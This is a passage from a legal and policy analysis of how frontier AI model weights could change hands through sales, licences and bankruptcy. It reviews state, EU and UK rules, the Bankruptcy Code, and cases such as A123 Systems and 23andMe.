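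A laboratory that wants to release its next model has good reason to listen if U.S. officials dislike a proposed buyer. A bankrupt company with no next model has less reason to listen, and its creditors could object if it turned down the best offer because of an informal request from officials. Nothing public shows that the framework covers sales. It starts with a model's release, so it may not apply to an owner who keeps the model private.

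### Whether safety duties follow the model

Laws on frontier models could make the buyer take on the seller's safety duties after the sale. Whether they do depends mainly on how each law defines the company responsible.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish information about a new model when they deploy it and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer.

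If a buyer takes over the whole company, the company has still trained the model and keeps its duties. A large buyer could increase those duties, because its revenue would count too. A buyer of only the weights has not trained the model, and fine-tuning it would not normally change that, because fine-tuning would take only a tiny fraction of the computing used in training. The duties would stay with the seller, even though it no longer had the model. SB 53 would not prevent the sale, because a transfer that the seller agrees to is unlikely to count as unauthorised.

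Even before a sale, a laboratory close to failure could easily earn less than the revenue threshold of $500 million a year. It would then not have to publish a framework for protecting its weights at the time it was most likely to lose them.

The New York legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Under that version, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the developer under the law. This is a sensible rule for an outright sale, but it would not cover most licences, or a sale in which the seller kept even a limited right to the model. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to SB 53, so a buyer cannot assume that the clause still applies in its original form. The Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

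The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to override or penalise state AI rules that the administration considers burdensome. The law firm DWT (2025) expected the states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out.

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", which develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and keep adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it. As in California, a company keeps its duties when its owner changes. A company that bought the weights and sold the model in Europe under a new brand would probably become the provider, though it could argue that it had not developed anything. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone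 else's model as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

A buyer that kept the model for itself outside Europe would have no duties under the AI Act. None of these three laws requires a buyer to get approval before receiving the files, and a regulator would normally start asking questions only once the new owner was offering the model to others.

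### Voluntary promises and bills in Congress

In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might notice that a laboratory had no plan for what would happen to its weights if it failed. But the commitments are voluntary, and an outside buyer of a signatory's weights would not have made them.

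Of the bills before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would most clearly affect a new owner. It would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled technology from abroad. An American buyer could now keep a model on American servers, rent it to foreign customers and argue that it had exported nothing. The bill would weaken that argument if a control covered the model, but it would not stop an American buyer from acquiring the weights.

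A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model if it could show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. This power would help with a change of owner only if it covered private transfers of the weights as well as public release. The government would also find it hard to prove an imminent catastrophic risk if its only evidence was that the buyer was unknown.

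Congress could instead require every recipient of a sufficiently dangerous model to get a licence. This would raise a constitutional question, because American courts are suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they publish, and weights might count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether they do, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. A rule about selling unpublished weights to one customer would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing them.

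The table compares how the existing rules and promises would apply if an American or British company with no record of handling dangerous models tried to buy one in its own country. For the EU AI Act, the buyer is European.

| Rule or promise | Weights sold alone | Licence | Bankruptcy sale | Domestic buyer with no record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFIUS | Only if they amount to a US business | Probably not | Yes | No review, unless the buyer is acting for a foreign person |
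| UK National Security and Investment Act | Yes, with a link to the UK | Yes | Yes | A minister can refuse on national security grounds, but nobody has to report a sale of weights alone |
| US export controls | No list entry since November 2026; possible by individual letter | Yes, if a control applies | Yes, if a control applies | No approval needed to buy; a control could limit foreign access afterwards |
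| California SB 53 | Duties stay with the company that trained the model | Duties stay with the company that trained the model | No special rule | No approval and no duties for a model it did not train |
| New York RAISE Act, due in 2027 | The 2025 text moved duties to a buyer of all rights; the position after amendment is less certain | Not under the 2025 clause if the owner keeps any rights | No special rule | No approval; may take on duties |
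| EU AI Act | Probably, if the buyer markets the model in the EU | Depends on who markets the model | No special rule | No approval; duties begin if it markets the model |
| White House Accord | Binds nobody who has not signed | Binds nobody who has not signed | No known rule | No approval and no commitments unless it signs |

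## How bankruptcy law turns model weights into an asset for sale

No US authority has to decide whether an American company is a suitable owner of model weights. But if the seller is bankrupt, a federal judge must approve the sale, usually in open court. The judge mainly considers what creditors will receive. Congress wrote most of the rules for these sales in 1978, with factories, shops and leases in mind.

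Those rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, usually called the Bankruptcy Code. Courts have had very little chance to apply them to AI. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, found virtually no cases on AI assets. The 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai, which sold software for making apps, was mostly about whether the company had exaggerated its AI. Anyone predicting how a court would treat a frontier model therefore has to reason from other kinds of property.

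### The filing and the estate

A case normally begins when the company files a petition. Under Chapter 11 of the Code, the existing managers usually stay in charge while the company reorganises or sells its business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells the company's assets. The Code gives most powers to "the trustee", but managers in a Chapter 11 case have nearly all of them too.

The bankruptcy petition triggers an automatic stay, which immediately stops most lawsuits and debt collection. Without the court's permission, a lender can no longer seize the weights, and a cloud company that is owed money cannot take the copies in its data centre.

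The petition also creates the estate. Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes the debtor's interests in property "wherever located and by whomever held", so it covers weights on rented servers as well as those on the company's own machines. But the estate gets only the rights the company had. If a start-up built its model by fine-tuning another company's, the estate gets the start-up's files but is still bound by the other company's licence.

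In Chapter 11, the company's remaining staff guard the weights until they are sold, if the company can still pay its staff. In Chapter 7, a trustee is responsible for them. The trustee is typically a lawyer or accountant with no engineers, and may need former employees' help even to locate the copies.

### The bidding rules and the auction

The debtor next asks the court to approve bidding procedures. These set the auction date, the bid deadline and the criteria a bid must meet to qualify, according to Pillsbury's *Judicial Concerns in Allowing Late Upset Bids* (2024). The usual criteria include a deposit and proof that the bidder has the money. They could also make a bidder name its owners and describe its security measures, but nothing in the Code requires this. The debtor has a duty to get the best price it can, so it may worry that extra questions will scare off bidders.

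Before the auction, the debtor looks for a stalking horse, a first bidder whose signed offer sets the minimum price. If someone else wins, the stalking horse will probably receive a "break-up" fee to cover the cost of investigating the assets, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. If nobody else bids, the stalking horse wins, according to Mondaq's *Upset bids in section 363 sales*. So if a laboratory chose a careful company as its stalking horse, that company would get the weights unless someone offered more.

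A lender can also bid with its debt. Under section 363(k), a lender whose loan gives it a claim on the property can subtract what it is owed from the price, unless the court forbids this for cause. A lender with a $300 million claim can thus bid $300 million without raising new money. In a case before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Iowa, an auction website refused a lender's bid of debt for a building, and the best cash offer was $1.9 million. The lender objected to the sale and offered $3 million of its debt instead.

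A lender that wins in this way owns the weights. It may never have wanted to run an AI company and will probably try to resell them. The Code does not require the lender to show that it can store them safely.

If the sale is large enough to require a merger filing, section 363(b)(2) also cuts the initial waiting period for FTC and Justice Department review to 15 days, half the normal length, though the agencies can extend it by asking for more information.

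### What the sale order does

After the auction, the debtor presents the winning bid at a hearing. Judges generally ask whether the debtor had a sound business reason for the sale and ran a fair process. In one pandemic-era ruling, a U.S. Bankruptcy Court described this as "essentially a business judgment test" and said it defers to the debtor's choice of winning bid. Creditors can object, but a member of the public worried only about the model would probably have no right to be heard.

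The judge can then let the buyer take the property "free and clear" of other parties' interests. Section 363(f) allows this if at least one of five conditions applies to each interest:

- other law permits a sale free of it
- its holder consents
- it is a lien, and the price exceeds the total value of all liens on the property
- there is a genuine dispute about it
- a court could make its holder accept money instead

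Selling an asset free of the seller's old debts helps creditors, because buyers will pay more for it. It could also free the buyer from the seller's safety promises. Suppose a laboratory had promised an investor by contract that it would never let anyone use its model for weapons. In bankruptcy, the laboratory could leave that contract out of the sale, and the investor would have a claim for damages against a company with no money. The buyer would be bound only if it agreed to take over the promise, or if the court decided that the promise limited the property itself.

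The order does not protect the buyer from liability for what it does later. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to AI bankruptcies, makes this point about copyright. If the bankrupt company trained its model on pirated books, the sale may protect the buyer from claims about the training, but not necessarily from claims about its own use of the model. By the same reasoning, the buyer would have to obey any law on possessing or using dangerous models.

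An objector can appeal the sale order, but under section 363(m) a sale to a good-faith buyer stays valid even if the appeal succeeds, unless a court paused the sale during the appeal. A sale order normally takes effect after 14 days, but judges often waive this delay and are reluctant to grant longer pauses. One U.S. Bankruptcy Court refused a pause partly because it would encourage people to interfere with bankruptcy sales and would deter genuine bidders.

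Good faith here mostly means honest conduct in the sale, without fraud or collusion. A bidder could meet that standard while planning to remove the model's safety training the next day. Even a successful appeal could not ensure the return of every copy of the weights.

### Weights as trade secrets and collateral

According to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, the law commonly protects weights, "if at all", as trade secrets. Companies do not register them as they would a patent. Copyright protection is doubtful because it requires a human author, and a US appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a work made by a machine alone does not qualify. That case did not concern weights, but weights are also produced by an automated process.

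A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Baker Donelson points out that a company in financial trouble may have dismissed its security staff and cut its security budget, and so may struggle to show that it took those steps. A buyer could then receive intact weights but have little right to stop anyone else from using a leaked copy.

Creditors therefore have a financial reason to keep the weights secure until the sale, since a leak during the auction may leave much less to sell. The debtor should let bidders test the model on its own machines without giving them the files, because every losing bidder with a copy would reduce the value of the winner's purchase. For the same reason, a buyer will want the estate to erase its copies. This financial incentive helps safety only until the sale, because the buyer then owns the trade secret and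 is free to share or publish it.

The auction may also include know-how. Spencer Fane recommends that trustees look for value in a company's old chat messages, code repositories and engineering discussions, which other AI companies might buy as training data. Those archives may also reveal some of the company's training methods.

Lenders can take weights as collateral under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on secured loans that the states have adopted. A lender usually "perfects" its interest by filing a public notice that describes the collateral. If it makes a mistake in doing so, the bankruptcy trustee may be able to set aside its claim on the collateral, according to a conference paper from the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2019). The lender would then share the proceeds with the other creditors. Baker Donelson warns that weights may not fit the standard descriptions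 lenders use.

Uncertainty about who owns a model can also make its weights less secure. A bankrupt company often needs a new loan to keep operating until the sale, and it normally offers its assets as collateral. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (February 2026), Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues expect companies with unclear rights to struggle to borrow. A company that cannot borrow may soon stop paying the people who guard its servers.

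### When the bankrupt company holds someone else's model

Bankruptcy law normally lets a debtor transfer its contracts to a buyer even when the contract forbids it. Section 365(c)(1) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code makes an exception when other law lets the other party refuse to deal with anyone but the debtor. Patent and copyright law give owners that right for non-exclusive licences, on the theory that an owner should not have to accept a licensee it didn't choose. The buyer of a start-up that built its product on a licensed model will therefore probably need the model owner's consent to take over the licence.

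Courts disagree about whether the start-up can even keep such a licence for itself. Morgan Lewis describes three approaches.

| Approach | Where courts follow it | What it means for a company that wants to keep a licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical test | Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | It cannot keep the licence without consent if it could not have transferred it, even when it plans no transfer |
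| Actual test | First and Fifth Circuits | It can keep the licence as long as it does not try to transfer it |
| *Footstar* test | The bankruptcy court in Manhattan | Managers in a Chapter 11 case can keep it but not transfer it; a trustee can do neither |

The Third Circuit includes Delaware, where many large companies file for bankruptcy, and the Ninth includes California, where most of the leading American AI labs are based, so an AI company is quite likely to face the strictest test. But the cases are about patents and copyrights. If the law protects weights only as trade secrets, the answer may depend on state law, which is less settled.

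This right to refuse consent is about the closest thing in bankruptcy to a check on who may receive a model. If a company that held licensed copies of a laboratory's weights went bankrupt, the laboratory could investigate each bidder and refuse those it distrusted. But it could also refuse for commercial reasons, or consent to anyone who paid enough. The right does not apply when the bankrupt company owns the model outright.

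No court has decided whether a model can still be lawfully used after a company loses the licence to data it used in training. Spencer Fane sees arguments both that the weights depend legally on the data and that training transformed the data enough to make the weights independent of it. A cautious buyer would offer less because of this uncertainty, but the model would still work, so a buyer who did not care about lawsuits would have an advantage.

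### When the owner of the model goes bankrupt

A bankrupt company can reject burdensome contracts, and in 1985 a federal appeals court held in *Lubrizol* that these can include licences the company has granted. A business built on licensed technology could therefore lose the right to use it because the technology's owner went bankrupt. The Congressional Research Service (1988) describes the bill that Congress introduced in response, which became section 365(n).

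Section 365(n) lets the licensee either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term and go on paying royalties. A licensee that keeps its rights cannot make the bankrupt company provide support or improvements. Those rights also remain as they were just before the case began, so they would not normally extend to models that a later owner trains.

The licensee may also be able to demand the files. If its contract entitles it to a copy of the technology and the trustee has one, section 365(n) requires the trustee to hand it over when the licensee asks in writing. A licensee that had used a model only on the owner's servers could therefore gain custody of the weights during the bankruptcy. Section 365(n) does not create a right to delivery if the contract gave none.

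If OpenAI went bankrupt, for example, Microsoft could probably keep its rights to the existing models until 2032. Such rights generally survive a free-and-clear sale, according to Baker Donelson, so a judge could not end Microsoft's licence by selling the models to someone else. The auction winner may therefore be one of several companies with a lawful copy, and a judge who picked a safe buyer would have no say over the others.

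Baker Donelson thinks a licence to weights that qualify as trade secrets is likely to get this protection. A chatbot subscription may not, because the customer bought a service. The customer could cite *Mission Product*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision which held that rejecting a licence breaches it but does not cancel the rights already granted. Those rights would be of little use if the company switched off its servers.

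### Why bankruptcy triggers often fail

A clause requiring a laboratory to delete its weights or give them to a trusted charity if it files for bankruptcy would probably fail. Section 541(c)(1) brings property into the estate despite any provision that would take it away because of the company's insolvency or bankruptcy. Section 363(l) lets the trustee sell property despite such a provision, and section 365(e) stops most contracts from ending on those grounds.

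Congress made these rules because, before 1978, contracts often ended automatically when a company filed for bankruptcy, and a Senate committee found that this frequently hampered attempts to rescue the business. Without the rules, a favoured creditor could also arrange to receive the best assets when the company failed, leaving little for the others. A court would find it hard to make an exception for a laboratory's chosen charity without encouraging other companies to seek the same treatment for worse purposes.

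The ban on ending a contract because of bankruptcy does not apply when other law would excuse a model's owner from dealing with a new party, so the owner can probably still end a non-exclusive licence when the licensee goes bankrupt. A clause triggered by something other than bankruptcy, such as a failed security inspection, is more likely to be enforceable. A laboratory that had genuinely given another organisation ownership of its weights well before it failed would have less to put in the estate. But if it was already insolvent when it made the transfer and got little in return, the trustee could probably reverse it.

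Baker Donelson suggests that customers arrange for an escrow agent, a neutral third party, to hold a copy of the source code or weights and release it to them if the supplier becomes insolvent. Section 365(n) gives this arrangement some support because it protects a licensee's right to get the technology from someone else. These agreements are meant to keep the customer's business running, but they create another stored copy, which the agent may release to a customer whose security no public body has checked.

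### Public safety law in a bankruptcy

Other laws still apply in bankruptcy. Under 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), a trustee or debtor must manage its property according to the valid laws of the state where the property is. ABI's *Judicial Code 959(b) and the Stay Part II* describes a case in which a federal court held that Wilner Wood, a Maine company, had to get a state licence for its air pollution even though it could not afford to comply.

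A judge can apply this duty to the terms of a sale. *In re White Crane Trading Company, Inc* (Klein, 1994) concerned a bankrupt California furniture shop that wanted a liquidation firm to run a long "bankruptcy sale". Judge Klein refused to approve a clause excusing the firm from licensing and permit rules, and required its advertising to follow state law. When a new trustee found that the sale broke consumer protection law, the judge revoked the order.

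That helps only if a relevant law exists. If California required anyone holding a dangerous model to have a licence, a bankrupt laboratory would need one, and a judge could refuse to approve a buyer without one. No state currently requires such a licence. California's SB 53 would not stop the sale, though a laboratory it covers must keep following its own published safety framework while it operates the model. Most courts also apply § 959(b) only while the business is operating, so a trustee who has switched the model off and is just selling the files may not be covered.

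The police-power exception, section 362(b)(4), lets a government enforce health and safety laws despite the automatic stay. The government can sue to stop a violation, but it generally can't use the exception to collect money. A state attorney general could therefore go to court if a bankrupt laboratory left its weights on an open server in breach of state law. The attorney general would still need a law that the laboratory had broken, and selling weights to a stranger doesn't break any.

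The closest precedent for dangerous weights is a case about toxic oil. Quanta Resources processed waste oil in New York and New Jersey, and had accepted about 470,000 gallons contaminated with PCBs, which cause cancer. After the company went bankrupt, the trustee could not sell the New York site and decided to abandon it, which the Bankruptcy Code allows when property is a burden or nearly worthless to the estate. He removed the 24-hour guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million cleaning up the site.

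In *Midlantic* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". Before allowing abandonment, the bankruptcy court must set conditions that adequately protect the public. The dissenting justices thought it was usually enough to warn the authorities and let them step in, but they would have made an exception for a trustee who wanted to leave dynamite on a furnace in a school basement.

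A trustee might abandon the weights of a model that had lost its commercial value, stop paying for storage and forget about the copies. Old weights that are worthless to creditors may still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A court could use *Midlantic* to make the trustee erase the files or keep them secure until an agency collected them.

But the majority called its exception narrow, saying in a footnote that it covers "imminent and identifiable harm" and not speculative future violations. Unlike leaking drums of oil, weights harm people only if someone gets a copy and misuses it. The trustee would also have to be breaking a state law on storing models, and hardly any such laws exist. Finally, *Midlantic* limits only abandonment, and a trustee with a paying buyer would not need to abandon the weights. A lawyer could sensibly argue that a judge who must protect the public when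 a trustee abandons property should also do so when the trustee sells it, but the decision does not establish this.

A stricter rule applies to charities. Under sections 363(d)(1) and 541(f), a bankrupt nonprofit can transfer its property only as the law outside bankruptcy allows, which may involve the state attorney general. This rule would protect a laboratory's model weights only if the charity itself owned them, and not if it owned only shares in the laboratory.

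Congress added a check for personal data. If a sale would break the company's privacy policy, an independent ombudsman must advise the judge first. The Bankruptcy Code has no similar role for an expert on dangerous models.

### Two bids for a frontier model

Suppose a bankrupt laboratory's main asset is a frontier model. The case has run up costs of $50 million. The laboratory owes $300 million to a lender with a valid claim on the weights and $1 billion to unsecured creditors. An established company, whose security the government has checked, bids $400 million. A new Delaware company with unknown owners bids $450 million.

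| | Vetted buyer | Unknown buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $400 million | $450 million |
| Costs of the case | $50 million | $50 million |
| Secured lender | $300 million | $300 million |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $50 million | $100 million |
| Payment per dollar of their claims | 5 cents | 10 cents |

The price difference is only an eighth of the lower bid, but it doubles what the unsecured creditors get. A supplier with a $10 million claim would receive $1 million instead of $500,000. The lender is repaid in full either way and may prefer whoever can pay sooner. The laboratory's shareholders get nothing in either case. The cost of a safer choice would therefore fall on the suppliers, landlords and other unsecured creditors, who had no part in making the model dangerous.

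Sale orders usually call for the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so the judge does not have to accept the highest bid. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court, W.D. Texas (2019), wrote of "mountains of precedent" for rejecting the highest bid when it was not the best one. The clearest reasons for doing so are those that affect what creditors will receive, and several could apply to a sale of model weights.

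The unknown buyer might fail to pay. If the vetted buyer had left by then and the estate could get only $350 million from somebody else, the unsecured creditors would receive nothing. In that case, they would do better on average with the higher bid only if it had more than a 50% chance of going through.

Delay also costs money. If running and guarding the model costs $10 million a month, a five-month CFIUS review of the unknown buyer would use up the $50 million difference. The model would probably also lose value in the meantime as rivals released better ones.

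The vetted buyer might also be a creditor. If it held half of the unsecured claims and agreed to give them up, the other unsecured creditors would share $50 million among $500 million of claims, which is 10 cents on the dollar, the same as they would get from the higher bid. Or the vetted buyer might be the stalking horse, entitled to a $12 million fee if it lost. Paying that fee out of the higher bid would leave the unsecured creditors with 8.8 cents on the dollar.

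If none of this applies, the judge has to decide whether danger to the public can by itself count against a bid. The closest cases are about jobs. In 1993, Scholl, a bankruptcy judge in Philadelphia, had to choose between two bids for After Six, a maker of formal wear. The lower bidder offered the prospect of work to the company's former employees and had the support of the creditors' committee, but Scholl approved the higher bid "with a heavy heart".

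In an article on bankruptcy sales, ABI is more generous and says that a commitment to preserve jobs may make a lower bid the better one. But it also says it is unclear whether judges have the power to consider public interests at all. Silberglied (2021), a bankruptcy lawyer who reviewed the cases on jobs, found some passing remarks in support, but no reported ruling that approved a lower bid with no economic advantage for the estate. The Texas court's mountains of precedent probably consist mostly of cases where the lower bid was better for creditors in some other way.

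An insolvent charity may have to put its creditors ahead of its mission when it chooses a buyer. Ferdinands, a lawyer at King & Spalding, discusses a 2016 case about an insolvent New York nonprofit that ran housing for the elderly. Under state law, the mission can determine the choice of buyer if all creditors are paid in full, but the law is less clear if they are not. In this case, the unsecured creditors lose at least 90% of what they are owed, so they have a strong reason to object.

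The outcome may depend on which bidder the laboratory's managers recommend. If they recommend the vetted buyer, give financial reasons and have the creditors' committee's support, a judge can defer to them and would probably approve the sale. If they recommend the unknown buyer, a judge who wanted to block the sale would have to overrule them on grounds of public danger, with no statute on dangerous models and little precedent to rely on. An appeal court might well reverse that decision.

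The judge could still reasonably insist on the names of the people behind the Delaware company, because it is hard to find that a buyer acted in good faith without knowing who the buyer is. That might expose a criminal or a foreign government. It would not help much with an honest buyer who planned to keep the model on a badly protected server, since that buyer could answer every question truthfully and still buy the model.

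### Foreclosure without a judge

If a borrower defaults, Article 9 lets the lender take the collateral without waiting for a bankruptcy or going to court, provided it does not breach the peace. The lender can then sell the collateral publicly or privately. It must usually notify the borrower and certain other creditors first, and every aspect of the sale must be commercially reasonable. This last requirement protects the borrower from a sale at an unreasonably low price, but it does not cover whether the buyer is safe.

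To take possession of the weights, the lender still needs the borrower or its cloud host to hand over a copy. If the borrower resists, the lender will probably have to go to court. If the borrower cooperates, the weights could reach a new owner in a private sale with no public hearing, and outsiders might not find out.

The laboratory can stop a foreclosure by filing for bankruptcy before the sale is complete. Bankruptcy helps safety by giving the public notice of the sale, but it can also hurt safety by opening the bidding to unfamiliar buyers. A lender selling privately could accept a lower price from a careful buyer, but it has little reason to do so and would risk a lawsuit from the borrower.

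### Administration in the United Kingdom

British law leaves more decisions to the insolvency official. A company, its directors or certain lenders can appoint an administrator without a court hearing, and the appointment stops most creditors from taking action. If rescuing the company is not reasonably practicable, the administrator aims to get creditors a better result than immediate liquidation would.

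The administrator can usually sell the weights without asking a judge, but if a lender has a fixed charge over them, the sale needs the lender's agreement or a court order. In a "pre-pack", the administrator negotiates the sale before being appointed and completes it on the day of the appointment or soon after. Most creditors learn about it afterwards. Creditors suspected directors of buying their own businesses back cheaply, so since 2021 a quick sale to someone connected with the company, but not to an unconnected buyer, has needed either the creditors' approval or a report from an independent evaluator.

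English courts also refuse to enforce clauses that take property away from a company because it has become insolvent, so a clause sending the weights to a charity would probably fail there too. A minister can still call in the sale under the National Security and Investment Act, but a pre-pack may be complete before the government hears of it.

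## Bankruptcies that put sensitive assets up for sale before 2026

Before 2026, no US court seems to have had to decide who should get a bankrupt laboratory's frontier model. But courts had approved sales of other assets that governments wanted to keep from certain buyers. In 2012 a Delaware judge let a Chinese buyer acquire a battery maker with military contracts, and in 2025 a Missouri judge approved the sale of a database of genetic information on 13 million people. US nuclear regulators also have rules for bankrupt companies that hold radioactive material. At a warehouse in California, dangerous stock changed hands without any such check.

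### A123 Systems, 2012 to 2013

A123 Systems made lithium-ion batteries for cars, power grids and the US military. It had received $132 million of a federal grant when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2012, reporting assets of $459.8 million and debts of $376 million, according to Financier Worldwide.

Johnson Controls, an American car-parts company, offered $125 million for the car-battery business. It then bid jointly with NEC of Japan at the auction but lost to the Chinese parts maker Wanxiang, which offered $256.6 million, according to *Skadden Represents A123 Before CFIUS* (Stone, 2013). Navitas Systems, an Illinois company, separately bought the military work for $2.25 million, less than 1% of the combined price. Bloomberg (2013) reported that this work included drones, portable power and pulsed-power weapons.

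Some members of Congress objected that Wanxiang would get sensitive technology that the government had helped pay for. According to the American Ceramic Society, the Strategic Materials Advisory Council, a group of former officials and industry experts, wanted the Treasury to block the sale even with the military work excluded. Johnson Controls had reportedly hired lobbyists to stir up opposition to Wanxiang. S&P Global reported that the judge said at the sale hearing that he was "troubled" by what an American rival might be doing.

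The judge approved the sale on 11 December 2012, while CFIUS was still reviewing it. Wanxiang announced on 29 January 2013 that CFIUS had approved it (Chase, 2013, *Wanxiang says panel approves A123 sale*). Wanxiang could not complete the purchase during those seven weeks, and Johnson Controls said it was still interested if the government refused.

That order of events would suit a foreign purchase of an AI laboratory. The court would settle the price, the weights would stay where they are during the security review, and another bidder would remain available. But if Johnson Controls had won on its own, CFIUS would have had no foreign buyer to review.

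Splitting off the military work would be much less useful for a model. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote in *CFIUS Clearance of Controversial Transaction Demonstrates Focus on National Security* that the parties most likely split off A123's military work to make approval easier, though it is unclear whether CFIUS had asked them to. Navitas could take over A123's government business separately because it had its own base in Ann Arbor and its own contracts. A laboratory could likewise sell its military contracts to one buyer and its model to another, but the second buyer would still get everything the model can do, because military and civilian users rely on the same weights.

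Even A123's split may not have fully separated military from civilian technology. Wanxiang got the technology behind the civilian products, along with plants in three US states, according to ABF Journal. Some of that technology was probably useful for military batteries too.

### The bids for 23andMe

23andMe sold home DNA tests that used customers' saliva to assess their ancestry and their risk of certain diseases. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, partly because of lawsuits over a 2023 hack that exposed the data of about 7 million people. By the sale hearing in June, about 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts, leaving about 13 million.

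The *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri describes an auction with seven bidders, held over three days in May. Bidding opened at $52 million, and Regeneron, a New York biotechnology company, won with $256 million. The runner-up, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a new nonprofit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up to buy the business.

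TTAM raised its offer to $305 million after the auction had closed. The court allowed a final round starting at that price, and Regeneron did not go higher. TTAM was also easy to defend on privacy grounds because it planned to keep the staff and the privacy policies. Judge Brian Walsh therefore never had to choose between a safer buyer and a higher price, which is the hard choice in the example of two bids for a frontier model.

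### What the ombudsman could do

23andMe first asked the court to rule that it did not need a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. Walsh declined, and the company agreed to an appointment at the end of April. The ombudsman's task included investigating the buyer's security programme and suggesting changes to the deal that would reduce the harm to customers (Guerrini and McGuire, 2025). A judge deciding whether to approve the sale of a dangerous AI model would need similar advice.

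The ombudsman, Washington University in St. Louis law professor Neil Richards, reported on 11 June that he could not be certain that the sale complied with 23andMe's privacy policies, or rule out that it would break state law. He wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before transferring their data. As a fallback, he suggested letting the buyer take the data but not use it until the customer agreed. That fallback would work badly for model weights, because a buyer who holds the weights can run the model in private.

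Walsh did not impose either version. He thought customers would see little change because the business, its employees and its policies would stay the same. TTAM might also have refused to complete the purchase at that price, and 23andMe could have sold the business in another way that did not require consent.

Richards also wanted TTAM bound to use the data only in ways consistent with customers' best interests. Walsh asked who would decide what that required, who could sue over it and where. He had no power to create such a system and suggested that Richards take the idea to Congress and the state legislatures. He also wrote that a court can do nothing to ensure the data's protection after a sale closes.

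A company can sell genetic data in bankruptcy without an ombudsman. At a hearing that month, recorded in *23 and You* (2025), Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Chuck Grassley argued that the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personal information leaves out genetic data. Walsh did treat 23andMe's electronic records as personal information, but he noted that when Invitae, another testing company, sold genetic data through a bankruptcy court in 2024, nobody objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman.

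### The states' objections

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the 23andMe sale. Most settled or stopped opposing it, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. Their laws generally require a genetic-testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring that customer's data to someone else.

23andMe and TTAM argued that bankruptcy law overrode these state laws because the company's privacy policy allowed a sale. Walsh, who knew of no earlier ruling on this argument, rejected it. He pointed out that other laws restrict sales of firearms, controlled drugs and human organs, and that nothing suggests Congress wanted bankrupt sellers to escape them.

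Walsh's reasoning would also help a state enforce a permit rule for dangerous weights against a bankrupt laboratory, although his opinion does not bind other courts.

The five states lost anyway, because of how 23andMe arranged the sale. The contract with TTAM allowed three ways to reach the same result.

| Route | What TTAM would acquire | Did the state laws require consent? | TTAM's extra privacy promises |
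| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct sale | The data and the rest of the business | The route most exposed to those laws | Included |
| Sale through a new subsidiary, the route 23andMe chose | Shares in a subsidiary that had received the data | No, Walsh ruled | Included |
| Reorganisation plan | 23andMe itself, with the data still inside | No | Not included; the company also expected to lose $20 million or more while preparing the plan |

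Walsh accepted that moving the data into the subsidiary was a transfer, but he read the state laws as allowing a company to move data within its corporate family to keep the business going. He concluded that selling the subsidiary's shares to TTAM did not need consent either, because the laws did not address a change of owner. California told the court, "It has always been a sale of DNA to a third party", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

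California's complaint is understandable, because TTAM ended up controlling the data however the sale was structured. A law meant to keep weights away from unvetted owners would have to cover changes in control of the company as well as transfers of the files. Otherwise, a laboratory could put its weights into a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary.

Walsh cut the usual 14-day wait after a sale order to 10 days because 23andMe was losing money daily, which left California little time to appeal. A federal district judge briefly paused the sale but found no evidence that Walsh had abused his discretion, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*. The federal appeals court also let the sale go ahead, and it closed in July.

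### Foreign buyers and the promises TTAM made

On 17 April 2025 the Justice Department told the court that national security rules restricted who could buy 23andMe's data. The company could not sell genomic information to firms at least 50% owned by companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and a few other countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says 23andMe Deal Could Prompt National Security Review* (2025). 23andMe said it would not accept bids from such buyers, and both finalists were American.

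These rules came from the department's Data Security Program, which had started that month. Adam Klein (2025) explains in his written Senate testimony, *23 and You*, that the programme applies to companies selling data they collected from their own customers and specifically prohibits certain transactions in human genomic data. It also requires companies in covered transfers to check the other party beforehand and carry out audits afterwards.

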